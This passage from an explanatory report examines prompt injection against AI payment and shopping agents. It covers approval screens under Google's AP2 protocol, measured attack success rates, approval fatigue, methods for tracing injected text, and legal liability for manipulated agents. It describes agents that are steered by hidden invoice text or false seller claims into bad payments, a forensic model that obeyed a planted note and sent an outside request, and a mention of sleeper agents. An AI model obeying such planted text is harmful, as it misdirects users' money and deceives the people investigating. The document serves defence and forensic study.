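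In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is absent. It was still the current version when researchers tested it in September. Google has also handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*. The alliance's payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will develop the protocol further. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that 0.2 is a pre-release number, so the details may change.

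The same group is working on Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google for use alongside AP2. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes it as a shared record of the actions a user has approved. Such a record helps when a purchase is later disputed, but it doesn't prevent the purchase.

### Who writes the prompt

In the invoice case, suppose the payment sub-agent asks Alice, "Pay 4,800 euros to your supplier?" She is expecting an invoice of about that size, so she agrees. The question omits the account number, which is the only detail that is wrong. Her software then attaches her approval to a payment order that names the attacker's account. Only the manipulated agents connected the question she answered to the payment order the bank executed.

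The bank could instead build the prompt from the payment order it is about to execute: "Pay 4,800 euros to the account ending 7731? Your company has never paid this account." It can take both facts from its own records. The attacker can't make this prompt show the supplier's usual account without also sending the money there.

The agent shouldn't write the approval display, because the person relies on that display to check the agent. A manipulated agent's description of a payment is no more reliable before the payment than afterwards. Even a model that hasn't been manipulated has to leave out details to fit a payment into one line, and it may leave out the account number.

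AP2 follows this rule in part. The trusted surface must run on deterministic software, and no LLM may handle its communication or processing, but the shopping agent still assembles the content it displays. If the user is present for the purchase, the shop's signed checkout limits what the agent can misstate about items and prices. If the user approves conditions in advance and then leaves, there is no checkout yet, so the agent writes those conditions from its interpretation of the request. The agent's provider may also supply the trusted surface inside its own app. The user then has to tell which part of the app a model controls and trust one company for both parts.

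Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogue 48 threats to version 0.2 and recognise that a deployment may fail to show the user faithfully what is being signed. The summary on the screen may differ from the data being signed. An attacker may take over the consent screen and have the user approve a decoy while a different mandate is signed. The basket may also change between the user's review and the signature.

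None of these is among the eight threats that Aviv and colleagues rate as high risk, though their scoring method may partly explain this. Half of each score comes from features of agents, such as autonomy and unpredictability. A fault in an ordinary approval screen would score low on those features even if it caused large financial losses.

One of their demonstrations needs no false display. A user asks for a camera for at most 50 dollars and will be absent when the agent buys it. One of the shopping agent's sub-agents compares the draft mandates with the user's request, but a recent change to the sub-agent's instructions lets it accept deviations that seem justified. The seller claims in its terms that a 50-dollar purchase may need authorisation for up to 80 dollars, and that the payee will be settled at checkout. The agent therefore drafts a mandate with an 80-dollar ceiling and no restriction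 on the payee. The screen shows both, but presents them as "checkout headroom" for a camera expected to cost 50 dollars. The user approves, and the seller later charges 80 dollars.

Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, state when the payee is unrestricted, and sign only the data it displayed. Signing only displayed data would prevent a mismatch between screen and mandate, but it would not have helped this user, who saw the 80 dollars. Aviv and colleagues also want the surface to reject a maximum above the user's own limit. That would have stopped the purchase, provided the surface got the 50-dollar limit from the user and not from the agent. They ran their demonstrations on a testbed they had built, because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. The camera case shows that such a purchase is possible, but not how many people would approve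 it.

### When the screen is accurate and the choice is bad

An approval screen can show a purchase correctly without showing why the agent chose it. Tests of shopping agents suggest that text in a product listing can easily affect that choice.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta published the first such test in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026). They used Gemini-2.5-Flash to build a shopping agent that followed the earlier version of AP2, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they put an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, and in 6 of them the result clearly contradicted the user's request. Without the instruction, the agent never favoured an irrelevant product. In another 10 trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded twice. The trials were few and used a single shopping request, but the contrast in rankings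 is large enough to take seriously.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a larger test on the unmodified reference code for version 0.2. The attacker was a dishonest seller who controlled the text and order of its own listings and the contents of any basket it signed, but not the user's request, the wallet or the model. The last column of the table shows what an accurate approval screen could reveal about each attack.

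| Attack | Success rate (95% interval) | Visible on an accurate screen? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to fetch another customer's payment details | 90% of 50 (79–96%) | No, it happens before there is a basket |
| An instruction to alter the basket, for example its price or payee | 56% of 50 (42–69%) | Yes, if the screen shows every item, price and payee |
| A false claim about stock or a successor product | 73% of 90 (63–81%) | Only a real product at its listed price |

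The third attack is the hardest for a person to catch. A seller might falsely write that the cheaper printer has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The agent relies on this claim and proposes the expensive printer. Alice's screen then shows the right name, price and seller, so she has no reason to refuse unless she knows that the cheaper printer is still on sale.

These rates are for small, inexpensive models. Louck and colleagues also improved the wording of the two instruction attacks over three rounds, and the first versions succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time. The false claim succeeded between 23% and 73% of the time across 17 Google models and 41% of the time on GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5, which often checked availability with the seller or declined to recommend the unfamiliar product. The choice of model therefore matters a lot, but a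 shop or bank that receives a signed mandate usually cannot control which model the buyer uses.

The reference code also relies too heavily on the user's approval. The sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves its mandates' conditions empty, so approval is the main remaining check on a bad basket. The sample for absent users does include a list of allowed payees and a price range. When Louck and colleagues applied those conditions to the results of a related test, the list rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a ceiling at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated ones. Ordinary software caught these without asking anyone, which is a strong reason not to make users check for them.

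Alice faces a similar difficulty with the bank's prompt, which is accurate but would look the same if the supplier really had changed banks. If she opens the invoice, she will see a different account number from the one on the prompt, because the attacker put his in white text. But if he had changed the visible number instead, the two would match and the check would falsely reassure her. Only information from another source, such as a call to the supplier on a phone number already on file, would let her judge what she is approving.

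### How carefully people read prompts

People who receive many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before it ran commands or changed files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. This rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

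A controlled study gives a better idea of how often people miss dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

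Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for. Differences between people may also explain part of the decline over a session, since someone who reaches 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. A bank payment is easier to understand than a shell command, so Alice would probably do better than 13.6%. Still, the study makes it hard to assume that a person who approved an act had read the prompt.

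The problem will grow with the number of agents per person. Biometric Update reports that NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference in 2026 that policies for agents must avoid consent exhaustion. At the same event, Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov said some people already have more than a hundred agents working for them. If a hundred agents each asked for approval once an hour, their owner would have to answer a prompt every 36 seconds on average.

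Reflexive and careful approvals both produce a valid signature, so an investigator can't tell them apart from the signature alone. A record of how long the prompt was on the screen, and how many others the person had answered that day, would give some indication of how carefully the person had considered it.

### Fewer prompts on a device the agent can't control

Defenders of human approval can reply that these results count against asking too often, and that a person should approve only a few risky acts, on a device the agent can't influence. Anthropic's figures offer some support. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may have wanted something else. But the difference suggests that people engage more with occasional questions about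 the purpose of the work than with constant questions about commands.

Someone still has to decide which acts are risky. Louck and colleagues tested a rule that requires confirmation when the user has set no budget and the basket costs more than the cheapest product that fits the request. It flagged all 68 baskets that the false claims had corrupted. Among legitimate requests for a more expensive product, it flagged all 16 that included no budget and none of the 8 that included one. This is encouraging for a rule that needs no language model, although a seller could avoid it by promoting a bad product at the lowest price. The test involved no people, and Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on the user actually reviewing the confirmation prompt.

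In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier model reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. It blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier would have allowed, so routine human approval added little protection, and requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943. For tracing, though, the classifier's permission can't replace a person's decision. If it allows a harmful command, the user never approved that command, and the authority for it comes from the general grant. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

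The trusted device protects what the person sees and helps to prove who approved. AP2 lets a bank, shop or wallet challenge a purchase through existing card checks, and the user can respond in a banking app. If Alice's agent runs on her computer and the bank sends the prompt to an app on her phone, the agent cannot change the prompt or approve the purchase itself. She loses this protection if she also lets the agent operate her phone.

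Forrest argues that a passkey or password doesn't show whether the person or the agent used it. His company, iProov, has released an open-source specification, HAPS, that adds a check for a live face. This would make it harder for an agent to approve its own payment, and harder for Alice to claim later that the agent had approved it. But proving that Alice was there doesn't prove that she read the account number. iProov also sells the technology it recommends.

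There is a good case for a few well-placed approvals on payments like Alice's. Her bank could skip the prompt for payments within her limits to accounts the company has paid before, and send one to her phone for each new account. She might then have received one prompt instead of forty on the afternoon of the attack. The bank should also keep a copy of exactly what it displayed, because her signature alone wouldn't show whether the account number was on the screen.

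## Whether an investigation can show that the agent was manipulated

Suppose the 4,800-euro payment went through, and Alice tells her employer that someone must have tricked the agent. An investigator has the agent's log, the mailbox and the bank's record, but no labels made at the time showing where the account number came from. To support Alice's claim, the investigator must show that the attacker's text was in the agent's input, that it changed what the agent did, and who put it there.

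Finding a hidden line in an email doesn't prove that it reached the model, that it affected what the agent did, or who wrote it. The line may never have reached the model, for example because the software that converted the email to plain text dropped it. It may also have reached the model and had no effect. In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in product reviews to make a model's summary complain of poor quality. The summary did so for only 30% of the products with one style of attack and 57% with another. So if an agent made a bad payment, finding planted text in its input doesn't prove that the text caused the payment. An investigator who can prove that the text reached the model and caused the payment may still not know who wrote it, because the email came from a genuine supplier's address.

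### Searching for the responsible text

*PIShield* (2025) points out that before anyone can trace an output back to a passage, someone has to detect that malicious text influenced the output. Alice's employer knows only that a payment went to the wrong account, which could be the result of manipulation, a garbled digit or fraud by Alice.

The most intuitive test is to remove a passage, run the model again and see whether the output changes. Researchers often measure how much less likely the original output becomes. If I is the user's instruction, T all the passages in the context, Tᵢ the passage being tested and O the output, the passage's score is

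sᵢ = p(O | I, T) − p(O | I, T without Tᵢ).

An investigator can score each passage by how much the model's output changes when that passage is removed, but this fails when either of two passages would have been enough to produce the output. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when a television series returns. One passage correctly states the date, and another instructs the model to output that same date. If either is removed, the other still produces the same answer, so both get low scores.

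Investigators can instead give the model one passage at a time and measure how likely the output is with that passage alone. This finds every passage that is sufficient by itself but misses passages that work only together. In one test, a planted passage gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea", and another told the model to answer a certain question with Bob's favourite phrase. Testing passages one at a time found 14% of the malicious ones.

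TracLLM found 95% of them. It can score a passage by how much it adds to various combinations of other passages, a measure called the Shapley value. Doing this for every passage in a long context is very slow, so TracLLM searches in stages. To find five passages, it divides the context into up to ten groups, scores each group and keeps the five with the highest scores. It then splits those in half and repeats the process until each group is a single passage. For 200 passages, this takes about six rounds. The full version also runs the search with the two simpler tests and uses each passage's highest score.

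Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds all the responsible passages in two idealised cases, one where any single passage is enough to produce the output and one where all of them are needed together. The search must also be set to return at least as many passages as there are to find. Real cases can be messier, but the proof covers the two situations in which the simpler tests fail.

AttnTrace, from the same group at Pennsylvania State University, is much faster. It uses a language model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier fragment of text affects the fragment the model is producing. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that simply averaging these weights works poorly, because only a few fragments in a passage carry a useful signal and the weights spread out when several passages push towards the same output. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five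 highest-weighted fragments in each passage. It repeats this on 30 random samples of 40% of the passages, so that competing passages appear together less often.

The table compares the methods on documents of about 11,000 words, split into passages of 100 words. The researchers planted the same malicious instruction in five places. Each method then selected the five passages it rated most responsible for the output of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

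| Method | Share of named passages that were malicious | Share of malicious passages found | Seconds per case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removing one passage | 17% | 13% | 192 |
| Testing one passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 22% | 17% | 2 |

Removal does badly here largely because each test takes out one copy of the instruction and leaves the other four. It would probably do much better on Alice's email, which has only one hidden line. The five copies also explain why testing each passage on its own does as well as TracLLM with a hundredth of the computation. When two planted texts worked only in combination, AttnTrace and TracLLM both found 98% of them, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389.

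Each method returns a fixed number of passages, so it would return five even after an honest payment. With a single planted instruction, TracLLM found 93% of the malicious passages, but only 24% of the passages it returned were malicious. An investigator can use such a ranking to decide what to read first. For some disputes, finding the right document is enough. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) lists tools that search at that level, which might pick out the supplier's email from that afternoon's forty emails.

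Companies that sell closed models don't give customers the attention weights, so AttnTrace uses an open model as a substitute. It found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's outputs, and removing the passages it identified cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. The drop is more convincing than the 92% figure, because the weights only show what influenced the substitute. In a case closer to Alice's, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to find a hidden instruction in an 18,350-word research paper that GPT-4o-mini had reviewed favourably.

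PromptLocate splits the input text wherever the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next, and never examines the output. A detector trained to recognise planted instructions in fragments then finds the earliest point at which the text so far looks contaminated, marks that fragment, and repeats the search on what remains. Finally, PromptLocate searches the text after each planted instruction for data that belongs to the attacker's task, by testing whether that data makes the text following it less predictable.

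On 144 contaminated tool results from AgentDojo's banking tasks, PromptLocate found 96% of the planted words, and 98% of the words it marked had been planted. Deleting the marked words cut the attack's success rate from 65% to zero. Across a wider set of tests, PromptLocate took about 11 seconds per sample on a modest graphics card. Jia and colleagues also tried eight attacks designed to evade it, and the overlap between the text it marked and the planted text stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

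These results are strong evidence that planted text is present, but weaker evidence that the text caused the agent's action, since PromptLocate would mark the hidden line whether or not the agent had obeyed it. PromptLocate would probably miss an attack that only changed the visible account number, because there would be no instruction to find. AttnTrace can in principle trace an output to false information as well as to instructions.

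An attacker who knows the investigator's method may do better than these tests suggest. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) examined tools that trace malicious code suggestions to their source. The simulated attackers padded their code with irrelevant material and added comments to mislead the model judging it. The paper's own tool, CodeTracer, remained effective, but the methods it was compared with failed completely on the case tested. Code suggestions differ from emails, but the result is a good reason to test a tracing tool against people trying to defeat it before relying on it in a dispute.

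### From one bad action to the whole attack

An injection can set off several actions, mixed in with the work the user wanted. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a GitHub repository. An instruction on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's SSH key, a login credential, and later clear its working memory. The agent also completes the upload. If an auditor notices only the cleared memory, the attacker's key stays registered. A tool that follows copied values wouldn't connect the two actions, because the command to clear the memory contains nothing from the page.

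AgentTracer starts from the suspicious action and goes back to the user's most recent request before it. A language model reads the agent's reasoning records to work out what led to each step. AgentTracer then checks whether each step's type of action, target and any conditions, such as an amount, were within what the user authorised. It traces the unauthorised steps back to where they began and reports an injection if they began with material from outside. Otherwise, it leaves open the possibility that the agent misunderstood the task or made a mistake.

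Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logged attacks, taken from two benchmarks and mixed with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. AgentTracer identified the log line where the planted text entered in about 94% of cases and recovered about 90% of the malicious actions. It located the entry point 18–54% more accurately than earlier methods. But all 600 attacks had succeeded, so an employer can't use these rates to work out how likely it is that a payment AgentTracer attributes to an injection actually resulted from one.

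AgentTracer's definition of manipulation is also difficult to apply to Alice's payment. When a user says "pay the bill in bill.txt", AgentTracer lets the file supply the payee and the amount, which is sensible because the user has said where to find them. By the same logic, Alice's instruction to pay suppliers' invoices could let the email supply the account number, and AgentTracer would then treat the payment as authorised and report no injection. It would report an injection if the authorised targets were the accounts in the company's supplier register. Its finding on whether an injection caused the payment would therefore depend on how someone had interpreted the authority Alice gave.

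### Forty reruns of Alice's payment

Once a search has pointed to the hidden line, the investigator can test its effect. Suppose the company has kept everything the agent read that afternoon. The investigator rebuilds the context, connects the agent to a simulated bank, and runs the task 20 times with the email as it arrived and 20 times with the hidden line deleted. In this invented example, the agent pays the new account in 17 of the 20 runs with the line and in none of the runs without it.

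Chance is a very poor explanation for this difference. If the line had no effect, the 17 payments could have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs. The probability that all of them would fall among the 20 runs with the line is

C(20, 17) / C(40, 17) = 1,140 / 88,732,378,800,

or about one in 78 million.

The size of the effect is less certain. With 20 runs of each kind, the 95% range for the true payment rate is 62–97% with the line and 0–17% without it. If p₁ is the rate with the line and p₀ the rate without it, the share of payments that needed the line is

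(p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

assuming that the line never prevents a payment to that account. The measured rates give 100%. The least favourable ends of the two ranges give (0.62 − 0.17) / 0.62, or about 73%. Even on that reading, the agent probably wouldn't have paid the attacker without the line.

However, the zero alone doesn't show that the instruction caused the payments. The attacker's account number appears only in the hidden line, so deleting that line also removes the number, and an agent can hardly pay an account it has never seen. The investigator should also try a version that keeps the number but removes the instruction to use it. If the agent still pays the attacker's account about 17 times in 20, it may be choosing the wrong number from a confusing invoice, and an honest supplier who left an old account number in a template could have caused the same payment. If the payments stop, the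 instruction caused them.

Even a well-designed rerun only reconstructs what happened that afternoon. The vendor may have replaced the model since then, and a newer version might ignore the line in all 20 runs even though the old one obeyed it. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks succeeded far less often against Claude Opus 5 than against the version before it. A newer model ignoring the line is therefore only weak evidence against Alice's account.

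Missing context can mislead in either direction. Suppose a colleague saved a note in the agent's memory telling it to use the bank details in the latest email, and the agent pays the attacker only when it has read both the note and the hidden line. If the investigator reruns the agent without the note, it pays the right account and the hidden line looks harmless. If the investigator includes the note, deleting either text prevents the payment to the attacker. The reruns can then show that the line was necessary, but not how to divide the blame between the attacker and the colleague.

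If either of two hidden lines would have been enough to manipulate the agent, deleting only one doesn't change the output. TracLLM handles this by removing all the passages it has identified and searching again if the output stays the same. An investigator running the agent by hand should do the same.

The fault could also lie in the model. Mishra and Sharad mention "sleeper" agents, which behave normally for many runs and later access sensitive resources. If an ordinary phrase in an invoice triggered such an agent to make a payment, deleting the phrase would stop the payment, even though the person who wrote it had done nothing wrong.

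### The agent's explanation as evidence

Asking the agent why it chose the account would take far fewer resources, but the attacker's text can influence the answer. In the comparison above, Llama cited only 17% of the malicious passages, while GPT-4o cited 60% on the same documents. In a separate test with planted false facts, Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage" to each malicious text, and the share that GPT-4o cited fell from 88% to 50% on one set of questions.

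Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is more useful than a later explanation, because nobody had yet asked it to justify the payment. If the reasoning mentions new bank details in the supplier's email, the investigator knows which passage to test. If it mentions only an invoice, the investigator still can't rule out the email, because the model may have used the hidden account number without mentioning it. The vendor may also keep the full reasoning private or provide only a summary.

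The attacker's text is in the context while the model writes its reasoning, so it can affect this record too. Yao and colleagues assume that attackers cannot modify the log, which is reasonable if the company stores it securely. But the manipulated model writes the reasoning part of the log, and AgentTracer depends on that part to connect one action to the next. If the attacker's text tells the model to describe the new account as the supplier's usual one, the log could contain a false explanation even though nobody altered it.

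A transcript in which the model recognises a suspicious instruction doesn't show that the model resisted it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) planted plain text on a disk image (a copy of a computer's storage) for a model to examine on an investigator's behalf. In one demonstration, the model identified the planted note, considered it and still complied, sending an outside request that could have warned the suspect. In others, planted text made the model relabel photographs it couldn't see and write a false integrity error to the examiner's workstation.

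Alice's investigator runs the same risk by giving the tampered email to a language model for analysis. The email could contain a second hidden line, addressed to that model, claiming that the supplier had confirmed the new account. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* recommends treating a model's output as "a hypothesis to verify rather than a finding to report". Much of the verification needs no model, because a simple program can extract all the text in the email, including white text, and compare each account number with the bank's record and the supplier register.

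### If Alice planted the text herself

Suppose Alice wanted to send the money to a friend and blame the agent. She could tell the agent to pay the friend's account and add the hidden line to the stored email afterwards. Reruns with the altered email might still produce 17 payments out of 20, because they show what the text can do and not whether it was there at 14:32. Several records could expose her:

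- The record of her instruction would contain the friend's account number.
- The agent's log might contain the email's text as the agent received it, without the hidden line.
- The supplier and the mail server might have unaltered copies.
- A fingerprint of the email in a tamper-evident log, registered on arrival, would not match the altered version.

A more careful Alice would get the doctored invoice into her mailbox before the agent read it. The text would then really have been in the agent's input and have caused the payment. PromptLocate, AttnTrace and the reruns could all give correct results, and her employer could still wrongly conclude that a stranger wrote the text. An agent obeys a hidden line equally often whether a stranger or Alice wrote it, so an investigator who considered a stranger ten times as likely as Alice before the reruns should still think so afterwards.

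AgentTracer wouldn't settle the matter either. Yao and colleagues consider attackers who can plant text in outside material but can't change the user's request, and they don't consider a user who plants the text herself. AgentTracer would trace the payment to an email, which counts as outside material no matter who wrote it.

The investigator has to look for whoever wrote the hidden line by other means. The mail server's delivery log shows whether the email arrived from the supplier's server or whether someone put it in the mailbox another way. If it did come from the supplier, the supplier's copy of the sent message can show whether the hidden line was already there, and its login records may show who used the account. In the review test by Jia and colleagues, PromptLocate could link planted text to the account that had posted it because each review belonged to a user. It missed 2–4% of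 the planted reviews and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the clean ones. But tracing text to an account doesn't prove that the account's owner wrote it, because an attacker may have broken into the account, including the supplier's.

Records of changes to the agent's permissions are also worth checking. If Alice had removed a rule limiting payments to known payees that morning, the investigator should ask why, although she may have had an ordinary reason. She would also have wanted to test her hidden line before relying on it, so the vendor's logs might contain earlier sessions with similar text. Finding none would prove little, since she could have tested it with another account.

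The receiving bank probably has the most useful record, the name of the account holder. If the holder is a friend of Alice's, that is evidence against her story, though an attacker could have used the friend's account without permission. If the holder is a stranger who passed the money on, Alice's story becomes more plausible, but the investigator still has to find out where the money went next.

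## Who answers for the act of a manipulated agent

Suppose the investigator has shown that the hidden line made Alice's agent pay the attacker. Someone still has to bear the loss of the 4,800 euros. A court would have to decide whether Alice's employer is bound by what the agent did, whether it must compensate anyone else, and whether it can recover the money from another party. The employer is the principal because Alice was acting for it. It may have to accept the debit from its account, but it may still have a claim against the company that sold it the agent.

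The table gives the likely answers for the false payment.

| Party | Is the employer bound towards it? | Must the employer compensate it? | Can the employer recover from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's provider | Only by their service contract | Rarely, unless the contract requires it | Perhaps, for breach of contract or negligence |
| Bank | Probably, so the debit stands | No, the bank has lost nothing | Only if the payment was unauthorised or the bank omitted a required check |
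| Genuine supplier | Yes, by the unpaid invoice | It must still pay the 4,800 euros | Perhaps in part, if the supplier's carelessness let the attacker in |
| Attacker | No | No | Yes in law, if anyone finds him or the money |

These answers are predictions from general rules. We know of no 2025 or 2026 judgment or regulator's statement that centres on a manipulated agent, though only a systematic search of court records and regulators' decisions could establish that none exists. The best-known earlier case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved no attacker. The airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

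### Orders placed by software

According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every American state except New York have adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)* (UETA). UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, which describes Alice's agent well.

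Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. In their comments, the drafters count the acts of a person's human and electronic agents as the person's own. They reason that a program is a tool with no will of its own, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

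Suppose hidden text makes Alice's agent order 40 printers from an honest shop. Under section 14, a contract can exist even if nobody knew what the agent was doing, so the employer can't avoid the contract just because Alice never saw the order. The comments let a person rebut attribution by proving fraud or forgery. They also consider a claim that a hacker intervened, but suggest answering it with a security procedure that shows the order came from the person's own business, as Alice's token would.

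The rules on errors help the employer very little. If Alice herself had typed 40 instead of 4 on the shop's automated site, and the site had given her no chance to correct it, she could withdraw from the purchase as long as she reported the error promptly, returned the printers and hadn't benefited from them. When a company's agent makes the error, UETA generally leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake, which usually favours a seller who had no reason to notice anything wrong.

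One of these rules could apply to the tampered invoice, though. Suppose the supplier and the employer had agreed that the supplier would sign its invoices and the employer would check the signatures. If the supplier signed the invoice but the employer didn't check the signature, and checking would have exposed the change, the supplier could refuse to be bound by the false account number.

Countries without such a law, or with an outdated one, can draw on the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide's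 factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, and all three point to Alice's employer. Attribution can't be denied only because the result was unexpected.

Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party can't rely on an agent's action if the employer could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the employer didn't expect it. The guide applies this rule to outputs affected by third-party interference, so it could cover actions caused by a prompt injection.

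For the 40 printers, the employer would have trouble meeting either condition. Prompt injection is a well-known risk, so a court might find that the employer could have expected something like this. The honest shop also had no reason to doubt the order. The employer would have a stronger case if the shop had planted the text itself, or if a ten-person office had ordered 4,000 printers. Article 8 therefore protects the employer against the attacker and against sellers who should have noticed what was wrong, but not against a seller who reasonably failed to notice.

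If the shop's side is also a program, it's less clear whose knowledge counts. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this but left the question to judges. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a trading platform led programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the winning side's programmer had known, found that he hadn't been exploiting anyone's mistake, and held that the platform had no right to reverse the trades. A shop that had programmed its website honestly would be in a similarly strong position.

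Neither text helps the employer with the supplier, which it still owes 4,800 euros after paying someone else. Under article 10 of the Model Law, the employer can't excuse its failure to pay on the sole ground that it used an automated system.

### Where the comparison with a clerk breaks down

One possible comparison for an AI agent is a clerk acting for an employer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which summarises American agency law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. A clerk has actual authority if he reasonably believes, because of what his employer has said or done, that the employer wants him to act. He has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that he may act, and that belief comes from the employer's own words or conduct.

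A clerk who pays a convincing false invoice probably has actual authority, because paying invoices is his job and he reasonably believed this one was genuine. If he should have realised it was false, the bank might still rely on apparent authority, because the employer had registered him as someone who could order payments.

Apparent authority applies fairly well to software, because it depends on the employer's conduct and the outsider's belief. The employer's system issued a token for payments of up to 5,000 euros, and the bank could not have known that the employer wanted to pay only real suppliers. The attacker could not rely on the same token, because he knew that the employer hadn't agreed to pay him.

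Actual authority is much harder to apply to a program, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court could ask how a reasonable clerk would have understood the email, but a clerk wouldn't have seen the white text, and if he had, he would probably have called the supplier. Unlike a program, which has no money or legal personality, a clerk can also be sued and may have to compensate an outsider for claiming authority he lacked. The Restatement therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, and a court should use the clerk only as an analogy.

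Agency law still applies directly to Alice, who used the agent for her employer. Attribution connects the agent's output to Alice as its user, and agency law connects her to the company. UNCITRAL leaves that second connection to existing law.

### When the bank must refund the payment

For an American company, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code mainly governs who bears the loss from the bank transfer, rather than UETA, because bank payments have their own rules. A payment order binds the company if the company authorised it under agency law. Even an unauthorised order binds the company if it had agreed with the bank on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. The bank must also have obeyed any written instructions that restrict which payments it may accept.

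The company can then get its money back only by proving that the order was caused neither by someone it had entrusted with payments nor by someone who had gained access to its payment systems. An attacker who steered the company's own agent probably had such access, so the company would bear the loss. But if the company had instructed the bank in writing to pay only the accounts on a list, the rule on written instructions would make it much harder for the bank to defend a payment to any other account.

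In the EU, where Alice works, the second Payment Services Directive (2015) requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A payment is authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank, and a valid token would presumably count as consent. The employer could argue that it consented only to supplier payments, but nothing in the token identified the suppliers' accounts. A bank that sends money to the account number on the order also isn't liable merely because the number was wrong, but it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

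A newer rule gives the employer a better chance of recovering the money. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a credit transfer and warn the payer if they don't match. If Alice's agent gave the supplier's name with the attacker's account number, the bank should have given a warning. If the bank skipped the check and the money went to the wrong person as a result, it has to refund the payment. If the bank gave the warning and the agent ignored it, the employer bears the loss. Companies can opt out of the check when they send payments in batches, which seems unwise for a company whose agent pays invoices.

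American consumers have more protection than companies. If someone without actual authority initiates a transfer from a consumer's account and she gets no benefit from it, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act usually limits her loss to $50 or $500, depending on how quickly she reports it. This limit doesn't apply to transfers by a person she gave the means of access to, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer use it. A bank would argue that she gave her AI agent access. She could reply that an AI agent isn't a person and that the attacker initiated the transfer. Both readings of the Act are plausible.

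### When someone else is harmed

The employer may also face claims from people who weren't party to the payment. Suppose hidden text makes the employer's agent delete a customer's files, and the customer sues in California. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This applies to the employer as a user of AI and to the provider as a developer. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

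The law removes one defence but doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The customer must still prove the rest of the claim, for example that the employer was careless to let the agent delete files. A defendant may present evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the fault of any other person or entity, so the employer can still blame the attacker, but not the agent.

How far that helps depends largely on whether the attack was foreseeable. A third party's foreseeable crime often doesn't excuse someone who should have guarded against it. After years of published attacks, a company would struggle to convince a court that it couldn't have foreseen a prompt injection.

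### What the provider owes

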